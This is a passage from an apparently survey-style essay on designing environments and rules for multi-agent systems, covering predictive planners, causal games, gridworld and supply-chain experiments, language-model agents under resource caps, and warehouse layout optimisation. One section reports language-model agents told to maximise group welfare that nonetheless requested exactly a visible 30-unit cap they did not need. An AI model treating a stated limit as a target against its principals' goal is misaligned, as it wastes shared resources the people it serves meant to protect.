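The players' policies are fixed in these experiments because the players stopped learning before the recordings began. Drivers who find a better route a month after a road closes do not have fixed policies, and a prediction based on their old habits may hold only for the first few days.

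**Do the recordings include states like the edited one?** If no recorded game passed through s, there is no data for the left side of the equation. The equation can still be true, but the network has to estimate that side from other states. Free-floating walls violate this condition.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that past behaviour may be little help in predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. They imagine an AI system that chooses treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. Both the system and its observers know exactly how each treatment turns out. The patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two sets of beliefs about the disease fit everything the observers have seen but lead to opposite treatments, so the observers cannot tell which set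 the system holds, however long they have watched it.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in advance. This is easier if the imposed condition was already common in the data, which gives a planner a reason to prefer changes that resemble existing variation in the data, like the missing walls in Harvest. The causal argument supports OBOE fairly well for those changes, but for a free-floating wall, success depends on whether the network happens to generalize correctly.

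### Equal on average, unequal every time

Even with perfect predictions, OBOE would measure inequality incorrectly, because it computes the Gini index from each player's average return. Suppose a new wall shuts out one of two players at random, so the returns are (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half. The average returns are (5, 5), which give an index of 0, but the index for the actual returns is 0.5 every time.

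This can reverse the planner's choice. If a second wall always gives returns of (6, 4), its index is always 0.1. A planner that wants equality will still build the first wall, because it predicts an index of 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

This method usually makes a change look more equal than it is, but it can also make it look less equal. If the returns are (10, 0) in half the episodes and (1, 1) in the other half, the average returns are 5.5 and 0.5, which give an index of 0.42. The average of the two episodes' actual indices, 0.5 and 0, is 0.25. The results differ because the large harvest dominates the players' average returns, while the average index counts both episodes equally.

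Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, discuss the general form of this problem. One can apply a measure to the average outcome, M(E[R]), or average the measure over outcomes, E[M(R)]. The two agree when M is a weighted sum, such as the collective return, and can differ for anything else. The right choice depends on the situation. A company that processes thousands of videos a day can judge its servers by their average performance, but a patient who has a treatment once cares about how that one treatment turns out. Similarly, if two players return to the orchard every day and take turns being shut out, (5, 5) may fairly describe how they do over time. Kramár and colleagues measure inequality within each episode, so for them using average outcomes gives the wrong answer.

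A network that predicted the Gini index directly would avoid the bias, but the planner would then need a new network for each objective. The planner could also predict a range of possible outcomes for the whole group and compute the index for each. The bias does not seem to be the main reason for OBOE's poor results with new walls, because the relational model scored lower on the two tasks about the total, where the bias cannot occur, than on the two inequality tasks (about 23% versus about 33%).

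### How a network can beat an exact simulator

The simulator-based planner's estimates are right on average but noisy, because each candidate's estimate is based on only four simulated endings. A network always gives the same prediction for the same state, and its errors come from what it has not learned. Training pushes its predictions towards the average result in similar states, so chance outcomes average out over thousands of games instead of four.

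In the previous section's invented example, only one of 16 candidates raises the total, by 20. A planner with four runs per candidate finds it about 26% of the time and gains about 5 on average. If the planner instead uses a network whose predictions for the 16 candidates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, it finds the good candidate about 59% of the time and gains about 12 on average. With a standard deviation of 20, it would do exactly as well as with four runs per candidate.

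Only errors that differ between candidates can affect which one is chosen. A network that overestimates every candidate by 50 apples still ranks them correctly. Running more simulations reduces the simulator's error, but running the same network again does not reduce the network's error.

Kramár and colleagues suggest combining the two. In Cleanup, for instance, a network could score all 36 candidates and pass the best four to the simulator. The same 144 simulated endings would then allow 36 runs for each of the four, which cuts the noise to a third. However, the network might discard the best candidate before it can be simulated, and this could happen often with free-floating walls.

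Checking a planner like OBOE also takes less work than building the benchmark for these experiments. One only has to make the changes it recommends and compare the results with doing nothing. The changes it rejected need testing only if one wants to know how much better the best of them would have been.

### Inferring what kind of agents they are

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, from October 2025, addresses the incomplete snapshot. Two people standing in the same place may respond differently to the same change because one is cautious and the other adventurous. The method, SWM-AP, infers such lasting traits from behaviour and builds them into a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts the next state and the group's reward from the current state, the planner's choice and those traits.

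The program learns the agents' traits without being told what they are. During training, one part of it reads a whole episode and assigns each agent a trait, and the program adjusts these assignments to help predict what happens next. A planner has to act before the episode is over, so another part learns to make the same assignments from the history so far. The planner trains in both the real environment and the learned one.

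The paper tests three kinds of planner, each trying to raise the group's welfare:

- One places five facilities on a grid where eight agents live. The agents have different preferences, and the planner wants them to visit the facilities as often as possible.
- One divides four agents into teams and can change the teams every ten steps. Each agent can produce one resource but can only store a different one, and it needs a teammate who produces what it can store. Larger teams cost more to maintain.
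- One sets taxes for the four house builders mentioned in the first section.

Only the first involves a physical change like those in the gridworld games. The others change the agents' relationships and payments.

In the team task, the traits helped the model predict an agent's next move. In one example, an agent stood where it could make an advanced product. A model without traits predicted that it would stay there, while the social world model correctly predicted that it would walk to a nearby resource. The program identified the types of agent less clearly late in an episode, when the state alone was enough to predict most of what would happen next. Training it only on the early, ambiguous states made the types clearer.

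SWM-AP got the highest final reward in the facility and team tasks and needed the fewest training steps to reach a set level. In the tax task it produced about as much as *PPO*, a standard learning method without a world model, but with more equality. The paper gives the most detailed figures for a larger facility task with 32 agents:

| Method | Final reward | Steps to reach a reward of 6.43 |
|---|---|---|
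| SWM-AP | 6.62 ± 0.06 | 274,667 |
| Dreamer (world model without traits) | 6.57 ± 0.06 | 300,800 |
| PPO (no world model) | 6.55 ± 0.03 | 353,600 |
| MBPO (world model without traits) | 6.43 ± 0.04 | 433,600 |

The differences in final reward are small, and with three runs per method, SWM-AP's lead over Dreamer could be chance. The reduction in training steps is clearer, as SWM-AP needed about 22% fewer than PPO, though only 9% fewer than Dreamer.

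Inferring traits partly removes one of OBOE's limits, because it can recover a lasting preference or skill that the snapshot leaves out. It cannot recover a plan an agent has just made unless the agent's recent behaviour reveals it. The world model also predicts the group's reward directly, so the planner does not have to compute an objective from each agent's average return. In the tax task, the agents keep learning while the planner learns, and the program updates its world model with their new behaviour.

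SWM-AP deals with unfamiliar changes by trying them. Its planner places facilities, regroups teams and sets taxes in the real environment throughout training, for 1 million steps in the basic facility task, 100 million in the team task and 500 million in the tax task. In the paper, that "real" environment is a simulation, so bad choices do no harm. A town that has never built a roundabout could not train such a planner from its traffic records. It would first have to build several roundabouts or pay for the simulator that OBOE was meant to replace.

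## When the agents adapt to the change

A player adapts when its policy changes. For example, it might learn over many episodes that a new wall leaves only one way into a room, and start guarding that entrance. A player with a fixed policy can still walk around the wall, because it can see the wall. Kramár and colleagues' experiments measure only how fixed policies cope with new surroundings.

A change that helps while the agents keep their old policies can fail once they adapt. Those policies suited the old environment, so some agents can usually gain by behaving differently, perhaps at the others' expense. In the Braess network, for example, the connecting road helped the first driver who used it but slowed everyone down once all the drivers had switched to it.

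### Before or after the agents choose their policies

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call a change *pre-policy* if the agents can take it into account when they choose their policies, and *post-policy* if they cannot. The distinction depends on what the agents know, not on the order of events. A road closure planned for next month is pre-policy for drivers who have already chosen a route around it.

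Let V(a, π) be the expected value of the planner's objective when it makes change a and the agents follow policies π. Let π(a) be the policies they settle on when they know about the change, and a₀ the null intervention. Then:

- post-policy effect: V(a, π(a₀)) − V(a₀, π(a₀))
- pre-policy effect: V(a, π(a)) − V(a₀, π(a₀))

OBOE estimates the post-policy effect. A planner that wants to leave a wall in place for years needs to know the pre-policy effect.

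Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not how hard-working the worker is, and decides whether to hire. University teaches nothing useful in this game. The payoffs are:

- worker: 5 for getting the job, minus the cost of university, which is 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one
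- firm: 3 for hiring a hard-working worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard-working one and 0 for rejecting a lazy one

The game has several equilibria. In one, everyone goes to university, the firm hires all graduates, and workers get 3.5 on average. In another, nobody goes, the firm hires everyone, and workers get 5. The firm never meets a graduate in that equilibrium, so its policy towards graduates could be anything.

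Now suppose the planner sends every worker to university. If the firm doesn't know about the change, it keeps its old policy. Workers average 3.5 if that policy is to hire graduates, but −1.5 if it is to reject them, since they then pay for university and get no job. If the firm does know, it can no longer infer anything about a worker from a degree. Hiring is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 to the firm and rejecting is worth −0.5, so it hires everyone and workers average 3.5.

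In this version, the firm's adaptation protects the workers from a bad outcome, but it can cause one if only a quarter of them are hard-working. In one equilibrium of that game, all the hard-working workers and two thirds of the lazy ones go to university. The firm hires 40% of graduates and nobody else, so 30% of workers get jobs. A planner that wants more employment could send everyone to university, which would raise that share to 40% if the firm kept its policy. But once the firm knows that everyone goes, hiring a graduate is worth ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 2 = −0.75 to it and rejecting one is worth −0.25. It therefore hires nobody, even though every worker has paid for a degree.

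Hammond and colleagues represent such problems as *causal games*, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Each point in the diagram stands for a chance event, an agent's decision or an agent's payoff. An extended version adds a point for the rule behind each of these, such as the firm's hiring policy. A post-policy change replaces an event or a decision without changing the agents' rules. A pre-policy change replaces a rule, and its effects can spread along the arrows to the other agents' policies. If no chain of arrows leads from the change to an agent's policy, the planner can treat that policy as fixed.

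### Changes that only some agents notice

A new wall may be pre-policy for agents who know about it and post-policy for those who don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to such cases. Its method orders the changes so that each agent knows about all the changes up to some point. It solves the game as the least informed agents see it, fixes those agents' policies, applies the next changes, and repeats this for the agents who know about them. The calculation is intractable for large games in general.

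In one example, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total.

The planner then decides to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. She now sees two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Bob still sees only the second and defects. If Alice is equally likely to cooperate or defect, their expected total sentence is 4.5 years, half a year more than before the offer, even though the offer can only shorten sentences.

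This result depends on Alice taking a risk for no benefit. Under the new rule, she goes free if Bob cooperates, whatever she chooses. If Bob defects, she serves five years for cooperating and two for defecting. A cautious Alice would therefore still defect, and the total would stay at four years.

### Walls and guarded entrances

When a game is too complicated to solve, a researcher can train agents from scratch in each version of the environment and compare the results. The comparison estimates the pre-policy effect but leaves out any habits the agents would bring from the old environment. Two studies, from 2017 and 2021, took this approach.

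In the 2017 study, Perolat and colleagues trained agents on their apple game, in which a player hit by another's beam is out of play for 25 steps. Besides total harvest and equality, the study tracked two measures:

- *sustainability*: the average time step at which an agent receives its rewards, averaged over all agents
- *peace*: the average number of agents in play, and so not knocked out, at each step

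In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that pick apples at a steady rate throughout score about 500 on sustainability, while agents that pick steadily but strip the orchard by step 200 score about 100. With 12 agents, the peace score is 12 if nobody is knocked out, and every 40 knockouts lower it by 1.

On an open map, the harvest collapsed after about 900 episodes of training and began to recover after about 1,500. Before the collapse, the agents had learned not to use the beam because it brought them no benefit. During the recovery they used it more and more, so peace fell while sustainability rose.

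In a separate run without the beam, the agents ended up with much less sustainable policies. A planner that tested removing the beam around episode 900 would probably have judged the change harmless, because the agents hardly used the beam at that point. The harm would have appeared only after hundreds more episodes of learning.

Perolat and colleagues then used walls to make territory easier or harder to guard. Twelve agents, all with beams, learned together on each of four maps:

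| Map | Advantage of the most successful early learner |
|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | Large at first, but temporary |
| One entrance to each region, with denser apples in one region | Large and lasting |
| Three entrances to each region | None |
| No interior walls | None |

When each region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to keep the others out could take most of the apples. If its region also had denser apples, which grow back faster, the other agents never caught up. More entrances or no walls prevented this and made the returns more equal.

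The study compares these maps only on equality, so it does not establish how the walls affected the total harvest, sustainability or peace.

In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, where the players' policies were fixed, removing a random stretch of wall hardly changed the Gini index. Those experiments used a different game and removed much less wall, so comparing them with Perolat and colleagues' result does not isolate the effect of learning. But the inequality in Perolat and colleagues' result arose because players learned that an entrance was worth guarding, which players with fixed policies cannot do.

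### Machines that repair themselves

*Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (Bakker, Everett and colleagues, 2021) studies how agents learn to help one another. In its game, Supply Chain, four agents each own a processing station, and goods travel from one station to the next. Goods wait at a station until its owner processes them, which earns the owner a reward of 1. Each time the owner processes goods, the station has a 25% chance of breaking down. Repairing it takes two agents, one on the station and one on a nearby tile. The helper earns nothing and cannot process its own goods in the meantime.

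In a typical run, the agents learned to cooperate in sudden jumps:

1. For the first 20 million training steps, they mostly learned to process goods. The agent nearest the source earned the most.
2. By 40 million steps, agent 2 was regularly helping to repair station 1, since its own goods had to come through there.
3. By 120 million steps, agent 1 was helping agent 2 in return, which sharply increased agent 2's reward. Agent 4 had begun to help agent 3.
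4. After that, agent 3 also returned the help it received, and a substantial number of goods reached the end of the chain.

Bakker and colleagues describe these jumps as shifts between equilibria, but the first three phases were not strictly equilibria, because each ended when an agent found it could do better by changing its own behaviour. Because of these jumps, a planner comparing layouts could get a very different answer by testing after 30 million steps than after 200 million.

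The help was also conditional. When Bakker and colleagues replaced agent 3 with one that had never learned to help, agent 4 stopped repairing agent 3's station.

They then changed the environment in several ways and trained new agents each time:

| Change | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Broken stations can repair themselves | Less mutual help, with no significant gain in total reward |
| Each agent always works at the same station | Agents do not learn to help one another |
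| Stations are farther apart | Lower total reward, but more mutual help |

Agents trained with self-repair had less reason to help one another, and mostly helped only those earlier in the chain, on whom their own supply depended. If agents had instead kept their old policies, they would have gone on helping one another while some stations also recovered by themselves, so output should have risen. Bakker and colleagues did not test self-repair with fixed policies, so their results don't show how much benefit adaptation cancelled. With eight runs, they may also have missed a small gain in output that remained after the agents adapted.

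Agents kept at one station settled for the goods they could process before the first breakdowns, although this arrangement could also seem efficient because each agent has only one job to learn. Helping benefits an agent only if another is likely to help in return, and agents that rotated between stations were better at discovering this.

The shape of the network mattered too:

| Network | Rewards of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total reward | Goods that reached the end |
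|---|---|---|---|
| Splits after station 1, with station 2 on one branch and stations 3 and 4 on the other | 125.9, 4.0, 55.8, 48.5 | 234.2 | 26.1% |
| Splits after station 2, with stations 3 and 4 on separate branches | 135.7, 116.7, 9.5, 7.5 | 269.4 | 8.5% |
| Splits after station 1 into stations 2 and 3, then rejoins at station 4 | 119.4, 31, 31, 17 | 198 | 8.4% |

A planner that maximises total reward would choose the network that splits after station 2, while a planner that wants to deliver goods would choose the network with two stations on one branch. In both networks, help developed mainly between neighbours who had a reason to help each other. In the network that splits after station 2, nobody had a strong reason to repair that station, and the station's owner earned almost nothing.

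When the branches rejoined, the agents settled into different patterns of help in different runs, so the rewards of agents 2, 3 and 4 varied widely between runs. Even a planner that retrained its agents for every layout could not have predicted from one run which agents would benefit. Bakker and colleagues present their specific findings as a demonstration of the method and do not expect them to hold in general.

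### Showing agents the rule

Language-model agents can respond to a change without training, as soon as someone describes it to them. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that comes close to comparing a post-policy change with a pre-policy one. Four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each sees how much all four tasks need and what they are worth, then makes one request. If the requests add up to more than 100, the agents receive proportional shares.

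The system cuts any request above 30 down to 30. In one version of the experiment the agents don't know this number, and in the other they do. Among agents that needed fewer than 30 units, the following numbers asked for exactly 30:

| Agents' objective | Cap hidden | Cap shown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 2.73 percentage points |
| Total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 5.47 percentage points |

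So some agents treated the limit as a target, even when told to maximise the whole group's welfare. Adding a short instruction to request only what the task needed brought the number back to zero in both cases.

The effect is small, since fewer than one in ten of these agents asked for exactly 30 in any version, but it may still matter to the group. With one of the four models, GPT-4.1 Mini, and the total-welfare objective, average efficiency was 0.825 without a cap, 0.958 with a hidden cap and 0.903 with a visible one. Showing the cap therefore lost about 40% of its benefit. Abdullah X found this pattern only after the main analysis and treats it as exploratory. The experiment also lasted a single round, so the agents could not learn from the results of their requests.

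The rules can have much larger effects when they determine how agents interact. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) placed language-model buyers and sellers in a small market and changed only the trading rules. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central system collected and matched all the bids, compared with 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

Part of this difference is mechanical, because a central system finds good matches that random pairing misses. But the best rules also depended on the model. Central matching worked best for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8% with it, compared with 81.4% in an auction where agents arrived one at a time and could accept existing offers. Gemini achieved 35.2% in that auction. A planner that chose its rules for one of these 2025 models might therefore have to choose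 again after an upgrade, even if the new agents had the same goals.

### How often to change the rules

A planner that keeps improving its rules also has to give the agents time to adjust between changes. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 workers with a language model and had another copy of the model, the planner, set their taxes. The workers chose their hours, and the planner could revise the tax rates once per simulated tax year. The planner tried to maximise a welfare measure that gives more weight to low-income workers.

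The length of the tax year made a large difference:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

The optimum is the best the planner can do when the workers respond to its taxes in their own interest. After a tax change, the workers took about 120 steps to settle on new working hours. A planner that revised the rates every 8 steps therefore judged each tax while the workers were still adjusting. It could abandon a good tax before the benefits appeared, or keep a bad one because the workers had not yet reacted.

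The planner did much better with tax years of 256 steps than with tax years of 8 steps, and the extra time for workers to adjust is a more likely explanation than the larger total number of steps. Despite having more steps, the runs with long tax years gave the planner only about 23 tax years to learn from, compared with about 39 in the runs with short ones, so it made fewer revisions.

The figure of 120 steps applies only to these simulated workers. A planner that moves walls or roads would have to measure how long its own agents take to settle, and wait at least that long before judging the change. This can be difficult. In Supply Chain, for example, rewards sometimes levelled off and then jumped again.

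### Steering the group through one agent

In all these cases, the planner changes the environment or the rules, and the agents can adapt in ways that undo the intended effect. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that relies on adaptation. The planner guides a single agent during training, and the others learn to work with that agent's new behaviour.

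The method is for teams whose members share a reward but could coordinate in several equally good ways, such as all keeping to the left or all keeping to the right. The planner prefers one of these equilibria and gives the chosen agent an additional reward for following it, while the other agents receive only the team reward. A small extra network, the pre-policy module, combines that agent's observations with a signal about the planner's preference and feeds the result into the agent's learning.

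This also makes learning simpler. Without guidance, agent A's best policy depends on agent B's and vice versa, so each has to keep adjusting as the other changes. Once the planner has guided agent A towards a particular behaviour, agent B can learn to respond to it.

The paper tests the method on a navigation task and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In Hanabi, the planner wanted the team to adopt a convention that human players use for giving hints. With one guided agent, the team followed the convention and played well. Agents that learned separately did about as well with this guidance as agents that trained jointly. With the additional reward but not the extra network, the team also learned the convention but played worse.

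Guiding every agent was less effective than guiding one. The teams did about equally well at their main task, but when every agent was guided, they often failed to adopt the behaviour the planner wanted. The paper's explanation is that it is hard to learn useful, compatible guidance for several agents at once.

To use this method, a planner needs access to an agent's training, which it would not need to build a wall. It also has to know how the agents' decisions affect one another, and the behaviour it wants must not conflict with the team's main task.

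The shared reward in Hanabi is an even more important limit, because it means the other players gain by going along with the guided player. In Harvest, each player keeps the apples it picks, so if the planner taught one player to leave apples on the trees, the others could pick them.

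## Layouts for robot fleets: shelves and obstacles

The robots in an automated warehouse have no goals of their own. Their operator can give them orders and rearrange their surroundings, so it has far more control than a planner has over drivers or players. The layout still matters a great deal, because the routing program that assigns each robot a path and prevents collisions can only use the aisles that exist. If most paths lead through a few aisles, robots queue there no matter how good the program is.

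### Searching for a shelf layout by simulation

Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues point out in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (2023) that neat rows of shelves date from warehouses where people fetched the goods. Rows help people find things, but robots don't need them, so Zhang and colleagues search for irregular layouts with a higher *throughput*, the average number of tasks the fleet finishes per time step. A robot finishes a task each time it reaches its goal, so driving to a shelf and then carrying the goods to a workstation counts as two tasks. If people also fetched goods, the objective would have to include the time they lose in an irregular layout.

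In their largest warehouse, the planner controls a storage area of 32 by 33 cells. Each cell can be a shelf, empty floor or an *endpoint*, which is a cell beside a shelf where a robot stops to load. That makes 3¹⁰⁵⁶ possible layouts, or about 10⁵⁰⁴. A valid layout has to meet three conditions:

- Robots can drive between any two endpoints or workstations without crossing a shelf.
- Every endpoint touches at least one shelf.
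- Every shelf touches at least two endpoints, so that two robots can use it at once.

The layout must also contain exactly 240 shelves, as many as the human-designed layout it replaces. Otherwise the planner could raise throughput by removing shelves. The planner may move every shelf, so this rule is not a modification budget. There are about 10²⁴⁴ ways to position the 240 shelves, including invalid ones.

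Random changes to a layout often break these rules. If a change turns one shelf into empty floor, only 239 shelves remain, and the endpoints beside it may no longer touch a shelf. A repair program then finds the valid layout that differs from the broken one in the fewest cells. It uses a yes-or-no variable for each possible type of each cell and expresses the rules as linear inequalities. For example, a cell can be an endpoint only if the number of shelves next to it is at least 1.

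To make sure no part of the floor is cut off, the repair program treats the warehouse as a network of pipes. One workstation must send a unit of flow to each non-shelf cell, and shelves block the flow. If every unit arrives, robots can reach all those cells. This requirement is slightly stricter than the definition of a valid layout because it also rules out an empty cell walled in by four shelves, which no robot could use.

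Repairing a layout can take two minutes and simulating it can take ten, so the planner can test only a tiny fraction of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues use an *evolutionary search*, which keeps an archive of good layouts and makes altered copies of them. It changes an average of two random cells in each copy, repairs the copy and simulates it five times. The archive has one slot for each combination of values for two features, the number of shelf clusters and the average trip length. A new layout replaces the one in its slot if its throughput is higher, so the operator gets a range of good layouts to choose from.

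A second version, called DSAGE, adds a surrogate. This neural network predicts how the repair program will change a layout, then how much time robots will spend on each cell, and finally the throughput. The search works as follows:

1. It repairs and simulates 500 random layouts and trains the surrogate on the results.
2. It runs the evolutionary search with the surrogate in place of the repair program and the simulator.
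3. It repairs and simulates a selection of the layouts that the surrogate rated best.
4. It retrains the surrogate on all the results so far, and returns to step 2 until it has simulated 10,000 layouts.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the best layouts in longer simulations. With 200 robots in the largest warehouse, all ten runs on the human-designed layout ended in congestion, meaning more than half of the robots were waiting at once. All ten runs on the optimised layout finished without congestion, with a throughput of 6.30. Optimising the layout raised the number of robots the warehouse could support from fewer than 150 to more than 300.

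The surrogate made little difference in that warehouse, where the search reached 6.27 without it. It helped more in a smaller warehouse where 88 robots carried goods between shelves, raising throughput from 5.33 to 6.34.

These comparisons somewhat favour the new layouts, because Zhang and colleagues chose the number of robots by adding more until throughput on the human-designed layout dropped sharply. With only a few robots, the optimised layouts were no better than the human-designed ones, because the search had optimised them for many robots. When it optimised the shelf-to-shelf warehouse for fewer robots, the resulting layout worked better with few robots. A planner that expects its fleet to grow therefore has to decide which fleet size to plan for.

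Rearranging shelves also can make room for only so many robots. In the most crowded warehouse, 60 robots filled 48% of the cells that were not shelves. The best layout from DSAGE avoided congestion in only three of ten runs, and the best layout from the simpler search avoided it in eight.

### Predicting congestion without simulating it

*Stress-Relief Annealing* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not use the simulator during the search. It predicts how busy each cell will be from the map and from how often robots visit each shelf and workstation. It needs no training and, unlike OBOE, no recordings of past traffic.

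The *load* on a cell v is the probability that a randomly chosen trip passes through it, if every robot takes a shortest route and picks at random when there are several:

ℓ(v) = Σₛ Σⱼ pₛ · qⱼ · bₛⱼ(v)

Here pₛ is the share of requests that go to shelf s, qⱼ is the share of trips that use workstation j, and bₛⱼ(v) is the fraction of the shortest routes between s and j that pass through v. If one of four such routes crosses v, that fraction is ¼. For a shelf with several endpoints, the method averages over them.

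Only one robot can occupy a cell at a time, so there is a limit c on how many can enter it per step. If the fleet finishes λ tasks per step, λℓ(v) robots per step have to enter cell v. This must not exceed c, even in the busiest cell. With ℓ* as the load on that cell,

λ ≤ c / ℓ*

Suppose half of all trips pass through a doorway one cell wide, and at most 0.73 robots can enter a cell per step. The fleet can then finish at most 0.73 / 0.5 = 1.46 tasks per step. A second doorway that takes half of this traffic would double the limit.

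Luo and colleagues measured c = 0.73 in their simulations. In the human-designed warehouse, ℓ* is 0.139, so about one trip in seven passes through the busiest cell, and the limit is 0.73 / 0.139, or about 5.25 tasks per step. Their method lowers ℓ* to about 0.060, which raises the limit to about 12. The search does not use c, because lowering ℓ* raises the limit whatever c is.

With 175 robots, the human-designed warehouse reached a median throughput of 5.4, slightly above the formula's limit of 5.25. The formula assumes that every robot takes a shortest route, so a likely explanation is that some robots made a detour around the busiest cell.

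### Moving one shelf at a time

Stress-Relief Annealing minimises a combination of peak load and average trip length:

E = α · ℓ* + L

L is the expected distance between the shelf and the workstation on a trip, with more weight on popular shelves. The method sets α so that both terms are equal in the original layout, then keeps it fixed. Starting from the human-designed layout, it repeats these steps 3,500 times:

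1. It picks a shelf at random, favouring those beside busy cells or far from the workstations.
2. It ranks all the free cells in the storage area by how busy they are and how far they are from the workstations. For a popular shelf, distance counts for more.
3. It goes down the ranking and takes the first cell to which the shelf can move without making the layout invalid. A move fails this check if it splits the floor into separate parts or leaves some shelf without an endpoint.
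4. It recomputes the load on every cell and the value of E for the new layout.
5. It keeps the move if E falls. If E rises by ΔE, it keeps the move with probability e^(−ΔE/T).

The temperature T falls steadily during the search. Early on, the method often accepts a worse layout, which helps it escape layouts that no single move improves. Later, it accepts almost only improvements. It returns the best layout it has found.

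The following table compares the results for 300 robots. In the uneven case, robots request 36 of the shelves ten times as often as the other 204. NCA, another method from 2023, uses evolutionary search to train a small network that grows layouts from a fixed pattern.

| Layout | Throughput, even demand | Throughput, uneven demand | Time to find the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 0.73 | 0.13 | – |
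| DSAGE | 8.23 | 8.26 | 19.2 hours on 64 cores |
| NCA | 9.24 | 8.53 | 29.6 hours on 64 cores |
| Stress-Relief Annealing | 9.25 | 9.81 | 19 minutes on one core |

The two older methods ran 25,000 simulations per search and took about 25 hours on average. Across all 64 cores, they used roughly 5,000 times as much processor time as Stress-Relief Annealing. With even demand, Stress-Relief Annealing only matched NCA's throughput. It achieved higher throughput when some shelves were much more popular than others, because it uses demand to decide where to put each shelf, unlike random mutation.

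Some of the difference comes from how Luo and colleagues set up the comparison. They simulated 5,000 layouts per search, half as many as in the 2023 study. The older methods, unlike Stress-Relief Annealing, also lost points for every cell in which a layout differed from the human-designed one. With a faster routing program, the older methods' searches took only about 2.5 hours. Stress-Relief Annealing was still much quicker, and its throughput with that program was 7.77 under uneven demand, compared with 7.14 for NCA.

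The new layouts also support more robots. With uneven demand, eight of ten runs on the human-designed layout collapsed with 200 robots. On the optimised layouts, one of 50 runs failed with 300 robots, and 12 of 50 failed with 350. In a warehouse twice as long and twice as wide, the human-designed layout collapsed by 450 robots, while the optimised layouts handled 900 robots in all 36 runs. The layout search for this larger warehouse took 12 hours on one core.

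The set of allowed moves mattered more than the method of choosing among them. When Luo and colleagues let a shelf move only to one of the eight cells around it, average throughput was 6.48 and 20 of 50 runs collapsed. Moving random shelves to random places anywhere in the storage area gave 8.88 with no collapses. The full method reached 9.57 with one collapse.

### When shorter trips bring a warehouse to a halt

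If robots never get in one another's way, a fleet of N robots whose trips take L steps on average finishes N / L tasks per step, so shorter trips raise throughput. For example, 100 robots would finish 4 tasks per step with trips of 25 steps, and 5 with trips of 20. Earlier researchers judged layouts by average travel distance, partly because it is easy to compute.

Luo and colleagues tested this objective by setting α to 0, so that only trip length counted. The search packed the popular shelves into a dense band in the middle of the warehouse, where they were closest to the workstations on average. They then ran 50 simulations with 250 robots and 50 with 300. All 100 collapsed, and none reached a throughput above 0.7.

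In the distance-only layout that Luo and colleagues examined, the peak load was 0.152, compared with 0.058 when the search minimised both terms from the same starting conditions. The load was higher because the short trips all led through the few corridors that served the central band. At a peak load of 0.152, the fleet can finish at most about 4.8 tasks per step, so in the example above, shortening trips to 20 steps would not bring throughput to 5. Additional robots only join the queues. Waiting robots then block cells that others need, and the congestion spreads until hardly any robots move.

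Luo and colleagues conclude that optimising distance "manufactures collapse". Their tests support a weaker claim, because the human-designed layout also collapsed in every run with 250 or more robots. The human-designed layout's peak load was 0.139, so the distance-only layout was probably somewhat worse. They don't report how the distance-only layout performs with 100 or 150 robots. It might do well there, since trips are short and few robots have to queue.

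The distance objective leaves out the delays that robots cause one another, which grow with the fleet. A planner that monitored only average distance would see its measure improve while the warehouse came to a halt. Testing with a small fleet might not reveal the problem either, so the planner would have to measure throughput with as many robots as it intends to use.

Peak load is also an imperfect proxy for throughput. In one test, throughput stopped improving after about 1,500 steps of the search, although peak load fell by another 19% over the next 2,000 steps. When Luo and colleagues started from a regular lattice of shelves with many equivalent aisles, layouts with a lower peak load tended to fail slightly more often. The predicted traffic still matched the simulated traffic well, but traffic was spread over so many aisles that the busiest cell no longer determined when the warehouse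 collapsed.

A planner can therefore use peak load to narrow down the candidates, but should simulate the final layout before anyone moves a real shelf.

### How much free floor guarantees that every robot arrives

Gao and Prorok (2022), in *Environment Optimization for Multi-Agent Navigation*, consider a more general problem in which robots must cross a space with obstacles, from a starting region to a destination region. The planner may move or reshape the obstacles but must keep their total area constant. Like the fixed number of shelves, this constraint stops the planner from emptying the space.

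Let n be the number of robots, r the radius of the largest one, and d the greatest distance between a point in the starting region and a point in the destination region. Gao and Prorok prove that the planner can arrange the obstacles so that every robot arrives without a collision if

free area outside the two regions ≥ 2 · n · d · r

The theorem also requires gaps at least as wide as the largest robot between neighbouring starting positions, between neighbouring destinations, and around the edges of both regions. For ten robots with a radius of 0.25 m that may have to travel up to 20 m, the free area must be at least 2 × 10 × 20 × 0.25 = 100 m².

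The proof has three steps:

1. Because of the gaps, each robot can get from its starting position to the edge of the starting region without touching the other robots. It can reach its destination from the edge of the other region in the same way.
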